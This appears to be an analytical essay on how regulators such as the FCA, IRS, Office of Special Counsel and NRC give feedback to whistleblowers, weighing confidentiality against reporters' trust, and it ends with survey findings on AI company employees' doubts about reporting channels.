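Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, took internal documents to *The Wall Street Journal* and the Securities and Exchange Commission in 2021 without first waiting to see whether a regulator would respond. Harry Markopolos, a financial analyst outside Bernard Madoff's firm, began warning the commission in 2000 that Madoff was a fraud and kept reporting for years with little response.

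Collecting more stories like these would not show how often silence leads to disclosure, because people who heard nothing and gave up leave no public record. Suppose 10,000 people report wrongdoing, 7,000 of them hear nothing, and 1% of each group goes public, whether or not they got an answer. Then 70 of the 100 people who go public will have heard nothing. Anyone who studied only those 100 might well conclude that silence led people to go public, even though it had no effect.

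Now suppose that silence doubles the chance of going public, so that only 0.5% of the people who get an answer do so. Of the 85 resulting disclosures, 70 (82%) will follow silence. In a collection of 30 famous cases, about 21 would involve silence if it had no effect, and about 25 if it doubled the chance of going public. Random variation could easily produce a gap of that size. Of the 7,000 people who heard nothing, 6,930 never go public, so no collection of famous cases can include them.

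Famous cases are unrepresentative in other ways too. HHS auditors examined the Abbott complaints because of a national recall and questions from Congress and journalists. If the inspectors had found the plant clean, the February message would probably still be in the archive, and nobody would know that the FDA had missed it. A reporter who was mistaken and heard nothing is also unlikely to become famous. Famous cases therefore probably overstate how often unanswered reports concern real dangers, while many ordinary failures to answer stay hidden.

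An inspector general could reduce this bias by starting from reports instead of scandals. Auditors could draw a random sample of messages from an agency's whistleblower inbox, including archived ones, trace how the agency handled each message and what it told the reporter, and ask the reporters what they did next. Some reporters would be impossible to find, but the sample would include people who gave up.

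## Why agencies withhold information from the people who report

Agencies sometimes stay silent out of neglect, as with the FDA's unwatched inbox. But an agency that is working hard on a report may also have good reasons to tell the reporter little. Suppose an accounts clerk at a listed software company tells a financial regulator that the finance director records sales before customers have signed, and the regulator starts to investigate. Almost anything it tells the clerk could do some harm, but the kind of harm depends on the message, and some of the risks end much sooner than others.

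### Protecting the investigation

The most familiar worry is that news of an investigation will reach the suspect. If the regulator tells the clerk that it will demand the sales contracts on Tuesday, and the clerk confides in a colleague, the finance director may find out in time to backdate signatures and delete e-mails. The FCA takes similar care with the firms it questions. *The UK FCA reminds firms about the confidentiality of information requirements*, an article by the law firm Allen & Overy, describes how the FCA asked a firm advising on a takeover for records of which staff had seen inside information. The FCA told the firm not to share the request outside its compliance team without consulting first.

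The need to keep an investigation secret from a suspect often ends before the case closes, because a suspect who has received a formal demand for documents knows about the investigation. It lasts longer if the agency is still looking at other suspects.

The clerk may also be a witness, and hearing about the evidence could affect the clerk's testimony. Suppose the clerk remembers seeing an unsigned contract in early March, and the regulator mentions that the company's e-mails point to 3 March. If the clerk later testifies that it was 3 March, nobody can be sure whether the clerk remembered the date or got it from the regulator, and the director's lawyer will ask about this. This reason for withholding information lasts until any trial and appeal are over, which may be long after the regulator has closed its own file. But it applies only to evidence, since telling the clerk that the case is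 still open would not change what the clerk remembers.

Investigators also need to hide the reporter's identity from the employer, so the FCA sometimes makes its inquiries indirectly. In the clerk's case, a regulator might ask ten software companies for a sample of contracts and present this as a routine review. The better the disguise, the harder it is for the clerk to tell, even from inside the company, that the regulator is acting on the report rather than delaying.

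The need to protect a reporter's identity is mainly a reason to withhold information from the employer, and it continues after the case closes because an employer can retaliate years later. Telling the reporter is risky only if someone else sees the agency's message or if the reporter behaves differently when inspectors arrive. The agency could ask reporters whether they want messages and, if so, how and where to send them.

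### Protecting the accused and the company

The finance director may be innocent. Perhaps a sales manager falsified the dates. The FCA explains in *Information we can share*, its guide for the public, that it doesn't usually reveal whether it is investigating someone, partly because the news can damage reputations. This reason can become stronger when the case closes, because someone the agency has cleared has the best claim to privacy. It mostly no longer applies if the agency publishes a formal decision against the person investigated.

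Employers have the same problem with data protection law. *The listener of last resort*, an article by Allen & Overy (now A&O Shearman), says they are restricted "to a certain extent" because feedback will inevitably include confidential information about other people. Yet it also notes that some employers now tell whistleblowers that an investigation is taking place and give them more information when it ends, so these employers apparently think the law lets them say a fair amount.

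The contracts contain business secrets that a competitor would like to know, such as the price each customer pays. The FCA argues that companies would be less willing to give it information if that information might become public. This reason still applies after the case closes, although prices go out of date.

Because the software company is listed on a stock exchange, news of an investigation could also move its share price. A clerk who learned of an investigation could sell shares or tip off a relative before other investors knew. This reason for withholding information no longer applies once the news is public or too old to affect the price, which may happen before or after the case closes. It rarely applies to a hospital or a small private firm.

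Most of these harms depend on the reporter passing the message on, deliberately or by accident. A&O Shearman warns that an unhappy whistleblower might publicise what the FCA had said, perhaps before the firm knew about the complaint. Thomas Drake's case suggests that this worry is reasonable, since an honest summary of the audit might have given him another reason to call a journalist. But the harm from a leak depends on what the message contains. If the clerk publishes a letter containing only "we expect to write again by June", little harm follows. The risk therefore ends once there is no other reason to keep that information secret.

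### What section 348 forbids

The FCA has also long cited *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, Section 348* (2000) as a reason for telling whistleblowers little. The section bars the regulator from disclosing confidential information without the consent of whoever supplied it and, if different, whoever it concerns. Information is confidential if it relates to the business or other affairs of any person, including a company, the FCA received it for its official functions, and it has not been lawfully made public or anonymised. The rule applies whether the firm volunteered the information or had to hand it over. The section sets no time limit, so the restriction continues after a case closes. Breaking the rule is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison.

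The FCA can lawfully disclose information in several ways, but not all of them help it answer a whistleblower.

| Basis for disclosure | What it allows | Value for answering a whistleblower |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Disclosure if the source and the person concerned both agree | Small, since asking the firm might reveal that somebody had reported it |
| Already public | Repeating information that has lawfully come out | Small, since the reporter could read it anyway |
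| Anonymous summary | Totals and summaries that reveal nothing about any particular person | Good for annual reports, poor for a letter about a firm the reporter named |
| The FCA's own functions | Disclosure to anyone, if it helps the FCA do its public work | Potentially large, but uncertain |
| Information the FCA created | Outside section 348 altogether | Potentially large, but FCA policy restricts it |

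Under an exception in Treasury regulations, the FCA may disclose confidential information to any person to help it carry out its public functions, according to the text in Better Regulation's *Regulation 3 Disclosure by and to the regulators, the Secretary of State*. The FCA also believes it may choose whether to use such exceptions and has no duty to consult the firm first, according to Allen & Overy's *Full disclosure where can documents disclosed to the regulator end up*.

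Information the FCA creates itself is perhaps more important to whistleblowers. The FCA's public guide gives as examples its opinion on whether a firm is complying with the rules and its view of what action to take when making inquiries. Section 348 therefore should not, by itself, stop the FCA from telling the clerk that it has decided to look into the matter, but FCA policy usually does. If the FCA told people when it was not investigating, anyone who did not get that answer could infer that it was, so it says that it can "neither confirm nor deny" an investigation. The FCA could relax this policy for whistleblowers without a change in the law.

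The line between information received and information created is less clear than the guide suggests. Allen & Overy's *Financial Services Authority v Information Commissioner* summarises a High Court case about the FCA's predecessor, which had sent researchers posing as customers to test firms' advice. The court accepted that the regulator's list of firms to test was not information it had received. But it held that the regulator could not name seven firms it had examined further. The regulator had already said publicly that advisers at all seven had failed to explain a risk to customers, so naming the firms would have revealed what it had learned about each one.

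A reply to a whistleblower always has this kind of context. Suppose the FCA writes, "We required the company to correct its accounts." The requirement is the FCA's own act, but the clerk can infer from it that the accounts were wrong, which the FCA may know only from the company's documents. Leaving out the company's name would not prevent this, because the clerk supplied the name.

### How the FCA reconsidered

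Before 2023, the FCA usually refused to say what it had done with information people gave it. In one case, it told a representative of a group of consumers that it would not disclose any action it had taken over a firm. The Complaints Commissioner (2023), who independently reviews complaints about the regulator, found this reasonable but described a "difficult balance" between confidentiality and giving consumers enough information to judge whether regulation works.

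Four months later, the FCA published its survey of unhappy whistleblowers and announced that the results had made it reconsider what section 348 allows, although the law had not changed. The FCA now thought it could give more feedback at the end of a case "where it is necessary to ensure whistleblowers have confidence in us" and to help it carry out its statutory functions. It promised that this feedback would include the steps it had taken, its reasons for acting or not, and the outcome.

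The FCA did not name the exception it was relying on, but its wording closely resembles the exception for its own functions. If that is the legal basis, the argument is that feedback gives whistleblowers confidence, confident whistleblowers send the FCA more information, and more information helps it regulate. The legal case for feedback would then depend partly on a link between feedback, trust and future reporting that researchers have barely tested. The exception seems easier to justify when the FCA needs something from the reporter during an investigation. For example, asking the clerk for a copy of a contract that the company says never existed would reveal what the company had said, but it would also directly help the inquiry.

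In 2023, the barrister Mukhtiar Singh wrote in Doughty Street Chambers' *The FCA’s new initiatives to improve its whistleblowing function* that it was unclear how the FCA could satisfy whistleblowers while section 348 still bound it. He suggested that the FCA might be relying on the exclusion for anonymous summaries, which might not give whistleblowers the detail they wanted, and that reviewing the section might be better. He did not discuss the exception for the FCA's own functions, which appears to fit the FCA's statement better.

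The law firm A&O Shearman thought that fuller feedback might be "easier said than done", because the FCA could accidentally disclose information it had received from a firm and commit a crime. Another law firm, Macfarlanes, suggested in *FCA plans response to dissatisfaction of whistleblowers* that policymakers might have to settle the conflict between firms' confidentiality and whistleblowers' confidence. Both are cautious comments on an announcement, and neither shows that the FCA's new reading of the law is wrong.

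A&O Shearman also objected that the FCA would have little or no control over what whistleblowers did with the feedback. This is only partly right, because section 348 also binds anyone who obtains confidential information from the FCA. If the FCA told the clerk what was in the company's contracts, the clerk could commit a crime by repeating it to a journalist. Section 348 would not stop the clerk from repeating anything learned at work, but the clerk might find it hard to prove where a fact had come from. Some whistleblowers might reasonably prefer a vaguer letter that they could show to anyone.

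The new approach has not ended refusals to tell whistleblowers what the regulator did. A former employee who had reported a firm in 2023 asked for an independent review in September 2025. In March 2026, the Complaints Commissioner (2026) replied that neither the FCA nor the Commissioner could disclose "what action, if any," the regulator had taken. By then the FCA was already sending some whistleblowers more detailed closing letters, which its whistleblowing manager Nicholls (2025) describes in *Strengthening trust*.

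After reading the file, the Commissioner did confirm to the former employee that the FCA had considered the substance of the report. An outsider can vouch for an investigation in this way without revealing its contents, and an agency that had done nothing could not easily get the same assurance. In another case, the Commissioner criticised the FCA for putting confidentiality before disclosure and for failing to get a complainant's information to the right staff, according to Financial Institutions News. Under a rule of silence, the complainant would not have learned that the information had failed to reach the right staff.

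### How four organisations respond

Employers face fewer statutes of this kind, but they also struggle to show people who report that they have acted. *Effective speak-up arrangements for whistle-blowers* (2016), by Vandekerckhove, Fotaki, Kenny and colleagues for the accountants' professional body ACCA, compares a hospital trust in north-west England, a European bank, an engineering company with more than 300,000 employees, and the central government of a South East Asian country. The researchers interviewed 26 people who ran the reporting systems there, such as compliance officers and investigators, and six outside operators and advisers. They also drew on 56 existing interviews with whistleblowers from health care, finance and defence.

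Researchers found three barriers to responding, one of which was anonymity. Someone at a bank sent in the same anonymous paper report three times. The bank had investigated and could not substantiate it, but had no address to send that answer to. At a hospital trust, an anonymous concern had reached the board, but the investigation was too slow for the employee who raised it. Unable to see any follow-up, the employee thought the trust had ignored the concern and went to the regulator, which then authorised an inspection.

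Interviewees said their messages to reporters were nearly always vague because of privacy law and the risk of harming legal proceedings. The last barrier was that colleagues often cannot see a sanction. If the software company gave its finance director a formal warning, the clerk would still see the director at the same desk the next morning.

To deal with these barriers, outside hotline companies offer chat rooms where an investigator can question an anonymous reporter, though the reporter can disappear at any time. At the bank, human resources staff kept in touch with the reporter while a separate unit investigated. This division makes leaks less likely if the person writing to the reporter has not seen the evidence. The researchers recommend giving reporters a rough timetable at the start and explaining which legal limits will apply to the eventual answer.

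The hospital trust published answers on its intranet to questions and concerns that accused nobody, such as a nurse's question about whether playing the radio during operations put patients at risk. The trust also put an employee who had raised an operational problem on the team that solved it. Interviewees in all four organisations said that at least half of the concerns they received were not about wrongdoing in the strict sense. Most of the reasons for secrecy don't apply to many of these concerns, so an employer can answer them openly and show other employees that it responds.

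The government and the engineering company relied partly on gossip. One official described demoting and moving a middle manager after a report, and said that "everybody knows why". Gossip seems a poor substitute for telling the reporter, because it exposes the manager anyway and colleagues may guess the wrong reason.

In *Designing and Implementing Effective Speak-up Arrangements*, a practical guide based on the same research, Fotaki, Kenny and colleagues argue that the response employees perceive matters more for trust than the actual response. That may be true, but an organisation that did nothing could use the same advice to look responsive. The interviews at the four organisations were with people who ran the systems, and the researchers did not measure whether any of these methods made employees more willing to report.

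### A scale of disclosure

An agency can choose how much to tell a person who reports wrongdoing. The information in the table comes from the clerk's case and is ordered roughly from least to most sensitive.

| What the agency discloses | Example | Reasons for secrecy while the case is open | Reasons that remain after it closes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receipt | "Your report arrived on 5 March" | Reporter's identity, if someone else sees the message | The same |
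| Who holds the case | A team's name and contact address | Reporter's identity; alerting the suspect, if the team handles only crime | Reporter's identity |
| Stage | Under assessment, under investigation or closed | Alerting the suspect, reputation, market-sensitive information | Reputation |
| Expected date of next contact | "We will write by 1 June" | Alerting the suspect, if the date follows the investigators' plans | None |
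| Type of action | A demand for documents | Alerting the suspect, reporter's identity, reputation, market-sensitive information | Reputation, and business information if the action reveals it |
| Reasons for closing | Too little evidence, or no power to act | Does not arise | Reputation, business information |
| Findings | The director recorded sales early | All of them, including the effect on witnesses | Privacy, business information; witness evidence until any trial ends; market-sensitive information until it is public |
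| Sanctions on named people | The company dismissed the director | All of them | Privacy, unless the sanction is public |

The reporter could pass on any of the messages in the table, but this matters little for those in the top two rows. Giving a date for the next contact is also nearly harmless if the agency writes to everyone at fixed intervals, because nobody can then infer from the date when investigators will act.

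The stage of a case is harder to disclose. A regulator with a "neither confirm nor deny" policy could tell every reporter "your case is open" until it closes, without saying whether a formal investigation has begun. That protects the inquiry, but because every reporter gets the same message, it gives them little evidence of whether the agency is working, as the earlier calculation showed. The message would still have helped the person whose complaint about Abbott was sitting in an archive, if staff had to find the file before sending it.

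Asking the whistleblower a question carries less risk than describing the evidence, and it also shows that somebody has read the report. If an investigator asks a clerk who reported wrongdoing, "Who normally files the signed contracts?", the question reveals little about the evidence and, because it is open, is unlikely to distort the clerk's memory. The FCA plans to have its assessing teams send such questions as early as possible.

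When an agency closes a case, it can often share its reasons for closing more easily than its findings. The FCA could tell a whistleblower "We have no power over this kind of contract" without disclosing anything the company told it. It would need an exception to section 348 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 to say "The company's records did not support your allegation", because that reveals information it received from the company.

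An agency that can't tell a particular reporter what type of action it took or what it found can still publish that information in anonymous form. UK government guidance, *Whistleblowing: for prescribed persons* (2026), requires most official recipients to write an annual summary of the types of action they took, without identifying the reporter or employer or compromising the confidentiality of an ongoing investigation. The FCA's *Prescribed Persons Annual Report 2025/26* mentions, for example, that concerns about a firm's leadership led to a review by an outside expert. The whistleblower might recognise the case, but most readers could not identify the firm.

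The strongest reasons for secrecy concern what investigators are doing and what they have found. They rarely justify withholding an acknowledgement, a contact address or a date for the next message. Complete silence can be right for a time, for instance if the reporter is also a suspect, police are about to search the office, or the reporter has no safe way to receive a message. Even then, the agency could warn all reporters at the outset that it may have to stop writing for a while, and it could write again once the danger has passed.

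## How four agencies tell reporters more

The FCA decided in 2023 to tell whistleblowers more. Three American agencies do so in different ways. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) must notify people who report tax evasion when their case reaches certain stages. The Office of Special Counsel (OSC), an independent agency, sends federal employees who make disclosures the official report on their allegations and lets them comment on it. The NRC writes at set points to people who raise concerns about nuclear plants.

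| Agency | What it tells the reporter | When | What it holds back |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCA | The steps it took or did not take, and why | When the case closes | Firms' confidential information; usually, whether it is investigating |
| IRS | Referral for examination, tax payments, stage of the case | While the case is open | The auditors' findings |
| OSC | The agency's report on its own investigation | When the agency has reported | The whole report, if evidence of a crime goes to the Attorney General |
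| NRC | How staff understand the concern, its status, their conclusion | On receipt, about every six months, and at closure | Details of open investigations into deliberate wrongdoing |

### The FCA's closing letters

In September 2023 the FCA began a six-month pilot of fuller closing letters, which it described in a reply to a freedom of information request, *Information on whistle-blowers* (2024). Supervisors, the staff who oversee firms, recorded how they had assessed and resolved certain cases. The FCA put their answers into a template letter or e-mail, sent it to the whistleblower when the case closed, and asked what the whistleblower thought of it.

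This solved a problem for the FCA's whistleblowing team, which can't explain a decision to a whistleblower unless the supervisor who made it has written down the reasons. The team only logs reports and passes them to other departments, which decide what to do, as the Complaints Commissioner explained in April 2024. Having to write down their reasons may also make supervisors less likely to close a case without any.

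The FCA refused to release the whistleblowers' answers, arguing that publication would probably prejudice its work as a regulator. A count of satisfied and dissatisfied people seems unlikely to do that. The FCA had published such counts from its 2022 survey, which would have served as a rough baseline. According to the freedom of information request, 15 of the 21 respondents to that survey were dissatisfied and only two expressed any satisfaction. The FCA also withheld the free-text comments from 2022, so its refusal is not good evidence that the letters failed. By September 2024 it had not repeated the wider survey.

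The FCA kept the letters anyway, and its *Prescribed Persons Annual Report 2024/25* (2025) calls them "Enhanced Final Feedback". Someone later asked the FCA for its evaluation of the changes, or for confirmation that it had never done one. The FCA (2026) replied with documents that included the post in which Nicholls, its whistleblowing manager, treats a rise in reports as a sign of growing confidence.

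A closing letter does not help whistleblowers while their cases are still open. One whistleblower first contacted the FCA in February 2022 about alleged money laundering and asked for quarterly updates, which the FCA did not send. It apologised and promised "bespoke feedback" at the end of the case. In April 2024 it was still not ready to give this. The whistleblower told the Complaints Commissioner that the aim had always been "to see concrete actions taken", not to get updates. The Commissioner had read the files and could confirm only that staff had considered the information reasonably.

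People who wait longest for a letter are often those whose reports had an effect. In 2024/25 the FCA closed 521 reports that it had received that year, and 149 of them (29%) led to direct action. It also closed 1,242 older reports, and 759 of those (61%) led to direct action. The FCA was clearing a backlog that year, so the gap may be unusually wide. Still, a whistleblower who assumed from a long silence that the FCA was doing nothing would often have been wrong.

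About a third of reporters leave no contact details, so the FCA cannot write to them. It does publish anonymised examples, such as the case of a foreign exchange firm that withdrew its application for authorisation after a whistleblower revealed that it was already signing up UK customers. If a reporter mainly wants to know whether the agency acts on reports like theirs, such examples can stand in for individual feedback when the agency cannot reach the reporter or cannot lawfully describe the case. They can't show reporters whether staff received or understood their particular report.

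The information an agency gives a reporter must also be accurate. The FCA apologised to Simon Andriesz, a whistleblower who had worked at the brokerage BGC Group, for giving him misleading information about how he would qualify for legal protection. After Andriesz died in 2026, the FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, told MPs that it was important to reflect on how the regulator had communicated with him, as Norman reported in *We have to take difficult decisions with whistleblowers, says FCA boss* (2026). Rathi also pointed to the enhanced feedback of recent years, but better feedback at the end of a case would not correct wrong advice given at the start, when the reporter is deciding what risks to take. A review of the FCA's conduct in the case, due to report in spring 2027, will examine whether it met its legal duties and followed its own procedures, according to EconoTimes' *FCA Expands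 Andriesz Whistleblower Review, Sets Spring 2027 Report* (2026).

### Notices from the IRS

Section 6103 of the US tax code makes taxpayers' information confidential unless an exception applies. Because of this, people who reported tax evasion had little idea for years what the IRS had done about it. In 2015 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, warned that slow processing and poor communication might discourage whistleblowers.

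Congress added an exception in the Taxpayer First Act of 2019. The IRS must now notify the whistleblower within 60 days of referring a claim for an audit of the taxpayer, and again within 60 days of the taxpayer making a payment that the whistleblower's information helped to bring about. It must also generally share the status and stage of the case, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *IRS Doled Out $123.5 Million to Whistleblowers in FY 2024*. The whistleblower has to ask for this in writing, and the IRS can refuse if the answer would seriously impair tax administration.

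Suppose the accounts clerk's company also hid income from the tax authorities, and the clerk reported this to the IRS. The IRS would tell the clerk that the claim had gone to examiners, whereas the FCA would usually neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating. The clerk would next learn that the company had paid, perhaps years later. The law does not entitle the clerk to the examiners' findings in between.

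Both notices are good evidence that the IRS is working on a claim, since it can't truthfully send either one unless something has happened. But a whistleblower whose claim the IRS never refers will get neither notice, and must ask about the claim's status to learn more.

The IRS made 5,876 of these authorised disclosures in fiscal year 2023 and 5,646 in 2024. These totals do not give the share of whistleblowers who heard anything, because one person can receive several notices, often about claims from earlier years, and one submission can produce several claims. In 2023, the IRS assigned 16,932 claim numbers to 6,455 submissions.

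IRS whistleblowers can also earn a share of the money collected, which gives them an unusual reason to keep reporting. In 2024 the agency paid $123.5 million in awards on $474.7 million of recovered tax and other amounts, according to Don't Mess With Taxes' *IRS adds its support to informant protections on National Whistleblower Day*. The awards averaged 26% of the amount recovered. The IRS can pay an award only after the taxpayer has exhausted every appeal, so the notices also help whistleblowers judge whether years of waiting may end in a payment. The effect of feedback alone is difficult to isolate because whistleblowers may value the notices but report again for the money.

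### Answering back at the Office of Special Counsel

If a disclosure of wrongdoing seems likely enough to be true, OSC refers it to the head of the agency concerned, who must investigate and report back. OSC does not usually investigate disclosures itself. PEER, an advocacy group that supports public employees, warns in *Office of the Special Counsel (OSC)* that OSC usually takes far longer than the law allows to decide whether to refer a case.

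The agency's report must contain much more than an ordinary closing letter. It must describe the investigation, list any apparent violations of law, and set out what the agency has done or plans to do, including any disciplinary action. Section 1213 of title 5 of the U.S. Code (2023) then gives the employee 15 days from receiving a copy to send comments to OSC. OSC decides whether the agency's findings appear reasonable and can demand a supplemental report. OSC then sends the report and the comments to the President and the congressional committees that oversee the agency. It also posts them on its website, according to PEER.

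Suppose an engineer at a federal dam discloses that staff have been skipping the monthly tests of the spillway gates. The agency checks the maintenance log, finds an entry for every month, and reports that nothing is wrong. The engineer reads the report and comments that the staff wrote all the entries in December, and that two of the crew can confirm it. OSC can now ask the agency why it did not interview those two crew members.

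Without the engineer's comments, OSC might well have accepted the log. The procedure therefore uses feedback to improve the investigation, whether or not it builds trust. It also makes a careless report riskier for the agency, because someone who knows the workplace will read it and their comments may become public. The FCA asked the whistleblowers in its pilot what they thought of their letters only after closing their cases.

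Section 1213 makes an exception when the agency refers evidence of a crime to the Attorney General. The employee then does not receive the report, which reduces the risk of alerting a suspect or contaminating a witness's memory before a trial.

The right to comment was still in the U.S. Code in August 2026, but the U.S. Office of Special Counsel (OSC) has less money for each complaint. Its *FY 2027 Congressional Budget Justification* requests about $31.6 million, the same amount it received in each of the previous three years. Complaints rose by 64% in fiscal year 2025, according to *Federal whistleblower oversight has functionally collapsed* (2026), an ABNewswire press release on OSC's annual reports. If that is right, funding per complaint fell by about 39%. The press release also counts 30 substantiated cases of wrongdoing in 2025, down from 34 in 2024 and 44 in 2023.

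The press release's title goes further than these figures support. OSC also handles complaints about retaliation and other personnel matters, so disclosures of wrongdoing may not have risen by close to 64%. Still, the right to comment on an agency's report helps only employees whose disclosures OSC refers. If staff close more cases at intake because they are short of time, fewer people will have a report to comment on, even though the law hasn't changed.

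### Letters about nuclear safety

The NRC calls a safety concern reported to it an allegation. Within about 30 days, it normally writes to the person who made the allegation, restating the concern as its staff understand it. While the case remains open, it sends a status letter about every six months. Its closing letter explains how staff evaluated each concern and what they concluded.

The first letter is more useful than an automatic acknowledgement. If a welder reports that a contractor faked inspections of pipe supports, but the letter describes a complaint about the pipes, the welder can correct the mistake before an inspector spends a week checking the wrong thing. The later status letters are probably less informative, especially if they say only that the review continues.

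The NRC can often be open about its conclusions because many allegations concern equipment or procedures. Telling a reporter that a pump met its specification, for example, doesn't damage anyone's reputation. When the allegation is that someone deliberately broke the rules, the NRC has to be more careful, as it was about Millstone's past conduct.

All plants come under the same allegation programme, yet the number of allegations from a single plant can change enormously from year to year. The NRC's *Reactor Allegations from Onsite Sources by CY Received* counts those from current and former employees and contractors of the plants, together with anonymous ones. These are some of the plants:

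| Plant | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saint Lucie | 5 | 4 | 20 | 2 | 2 |
| Quad Cities | 1 | 3 | 11 | 3 | 1 |
| River Bend | 1 | 10 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| South Texas Project | 15 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Vogtle, new reactors | 28 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Millstone | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The fall at Vogtle probably happened because the new reactors were nearing completion and thousands of construction workers were leaving. The NRC's *Allegation Program 2024 Annual Trends Report* charts Saint Lucie and Quad Cities separately because each stood out that year. Reporting at Saint Lucie increased fivefold in 2024, then fell 90% in 2025. If the NRC had tried a friendlier letter there in January 2024, it could have mistakenly credited the letter with the increase.

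A rise in allegations could be good or bad news. Workers may be reporting more because they trust the NRC, because the plant has become less safe, or because managers have stopped listening to them. A survey of people who received the letters could help separate these explanations.

### Did more people report?

The FCA's numbers are steadier than those for a single nuclear plant, and the regulator interprets them confidently. In its 2025/26 annual report, it says a 22% increase in whistleblowing reports demonstrates the public's "continued trust". The *Prescribed Persons Annual Report 2023/24* and other FCA publications give figures over a longer period.

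| Year to March | Reports received | Final feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,153 | Limited |
| 2021 | 1,046 | Limited |
| 2022 | 1,041 | Limited |
| 2023 | 1,086 | Limited |
| 2024 | 1,124 | Fuller letters in the pilot, from September |
| 2025 | 1,131 | Fuller letters adopted |
| 2026 | 1,375 | Fuller letters |

Reports rose by only 4% in the two years after March 2023, while the FCA was testing and adopting the letters. The large increase came in the third year. Based on a rough calculation, the letters are unlikely to account for most of the rise, although they may have had a delayed effect, because people have to receive a letter, come across new wrongdoing and decide to report it.

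In 2025/26, 68% of people who reported to the FCA left contact details. If the same share applied to the 3,015 cases it closed in the two years to March 2026, the FCA could have written to about 2,050 reporters. It received 244 more reports in 2025/26 than in the year before. For the letters to explain the whole increase, about one recipient in eight would have had to send another report within a year that they would not otherwise have sent. This seems too many for people who may come across serious wrongdoing once in a career. Recipients might also have encouraged colleagues to report, though the American crime survey found no such effect within households.

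At the same time, the FCA restructured its whistleblowing team, introduced a new case management system and made its web pages easier to use. Whistleblowing claims at UK employment tribunals have also risen sharply. In *UK experts divided over sudden rise in whistleblower reports*, Hodge (2026) describes disagreement over whether the cause is better channels and protection, poor corporate governance, or AI that lets people write complaints faster. Any of these could have increased reports to the FCA even if it had not changed its letters.

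Comparisons over shorter periods are less reliable. Nicholls cites the 596 reports that the FCA received in the first half of 2025, up from 551 a year earlier, as evidence of growing confidence. If reports arrive independently at a steady rate, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large nearly one time in five. According to Financial Institutions News (2026), the FCA then received 405 reports between July and September but only 281 between October and December, slightly fewer than in the same months of 2024. Comparing only the final quarters of the two years would therefore suggest that confidence had declined.

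A change in how an agency counts cases can also look like a change in results. The FCA said in 2023 that about a third of closed cases led to action, and its figure for 2024/25 was 51%. But by then it had started counting every case it closed during the year, not just those it had also received that year. Under the old method, the 2024/25 figure would have been 29%. The figure fell to 42% in 2025/26 under the new method. None of these changes shows that the letters made investigations better or worse.

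The IRS figures similarly cannot show whether the new notices attracted claims, because they cover only years after the 2019 Act. The agency established 14,926 award claims in fiscal year 2024, 13% above the average of the previous four years but 12% below 2023. Later figures will be no easier to interpret, because the IRS simplified filing with an online claim form in December 2025 (IRS, *Whistleblower Office announces new digital Form 211*, 2025).

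The FCA's pilot could have avoided many of these problems by choosing its cases at random. It covered only "certain" cases, so the FCA was presumably closing others with the old kind of letter during the same six months. It could then have asked both groups the same questions and compared their answers. Even a few hundred cases might have been enough to detect a large difference in satisfaction, but would have been far too few to detect a change in how often people report again.

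### Has feedback damaged investigations?

Documented cases of an agency harming its own investigation by telling a reporter too much are hard to find. The FCA relies on predictions to argue for secrecy. When it refused in January 2026 to release details of its whistleblowing procedures, it argued that publication might help some firms circumvent its processes and that the harm would probably occur over time, but it cited no occasion when this had happened. Telling one reporter that a case has reached the next stage is also much less risky than publishing an agency's tactics to every firm.

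The IRS is the best place to look for harm from feedback because it contacts reporters while examinations are still open. It made more than 11,500 authorised disclosures in two years. If these disclosures often led taxpayers to hide money or destroy records, the IRS should by now have examples to show Congress and a strong reason to ask it to change the law back.

The lack of known examples is only weak evidence that the notices are safe. A taxpayer who hears about an examination early and shreds a file may leave no sign that the file existed. Examiners who notice that something is missing may not connect it with a letter to a former employee. The IRS can also refuse to give status information in the most delicate cases, so its record partly reflects careful choices about what to disclose.

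The other procedures are a weaker test of whether disclosure is safe, because each discloses most when it can do little damage. The FCA sends its fuller letter after closing the case. OSC sends the employee a report that the agency has already finished, and sends nothing if the evidence goes to the Attorney General. The NRC's first letter mostly repeats what the reporter already knows. If these agencies have avoided harm, that supports giving similar feedback at similar times, but it does not show that a regulator could safely describe its next move.

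The Treasury's inspector general for tax administration, who audits the IRS, could investigate this directly. Auditors could take a random sample of examinations in which the IRS notified a whistleblower before it first contacted the taxpayer. They could check whether records disappeared or money moved in that interval more often than in similar examinations where the notice went out later.

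## Where AI company employees have taken their concerns

Employees of AI companies have often told journalists about their concerns, possibly because official channels did not respond. There is little evidence about their reasons, and much of it comes from the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit in Berlin that advises insiders and connects them with lawyers. AIWI also campaigns for stronger protections, so it has some interest in finding that the existing channels work badly.

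### What insiders told the AI Whistleblower Initiative

AIWI started in early 2024 by talking to about 170 AI governance researchers and a smaller number of company insiders. It then surveyed insiders anonymously, first sending a separate link for each company through its network and later issuing a public call. Its founder, Karl Koch, gave early results in *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, a 2025 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution.

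| What respondents said | Share |
|---|---|
| Had little or no confidence that the government would understand or act on a report | 100% |
| Could not name an organisation that supports whistleblowers | Over 90% |
| Did not know of their company's whistleblowing policy, though the company says it has one | 55% |
| Had low confidence in their own ability to judge a risk | About half |

Koch did not say how many people answered, so the 55% could be six people out of 11. If only ten people answered the question about government and all of them were doubtful, about a quarter of all insiders could still be more confident, even if the sample was random. On its campaign page, *AI Companies*, AIWI gives no percentages and says only that "a large share" of the insiders it interviewed did not know of or understand their company's system.

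The respondents were not a random sample either, since many came through AIWI's contacts. Over 90% of them could not name a support organisation, which is a little surprising because AIWI is one and it ran the survey.

Koch said many people at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind still expected their company to fix a glaring problem. But AIWI also found that employees suspected a report would be ineffective or even a trap. One expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation", and a former insider said managers automatically learned when somebody took internal whistleblowing training. In *Call on AI Companies*, a 2025 post about the same campaign, AIWI said it had an "okay" impression of one unnamed company's system.

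The doubt about government is the most striking result, but unanswered reports probably caused little of it, because few of these people can have reported an AI danger to a government and received no reply. One respondent would not report to a government "without knowing the appropriate contact person or agency".

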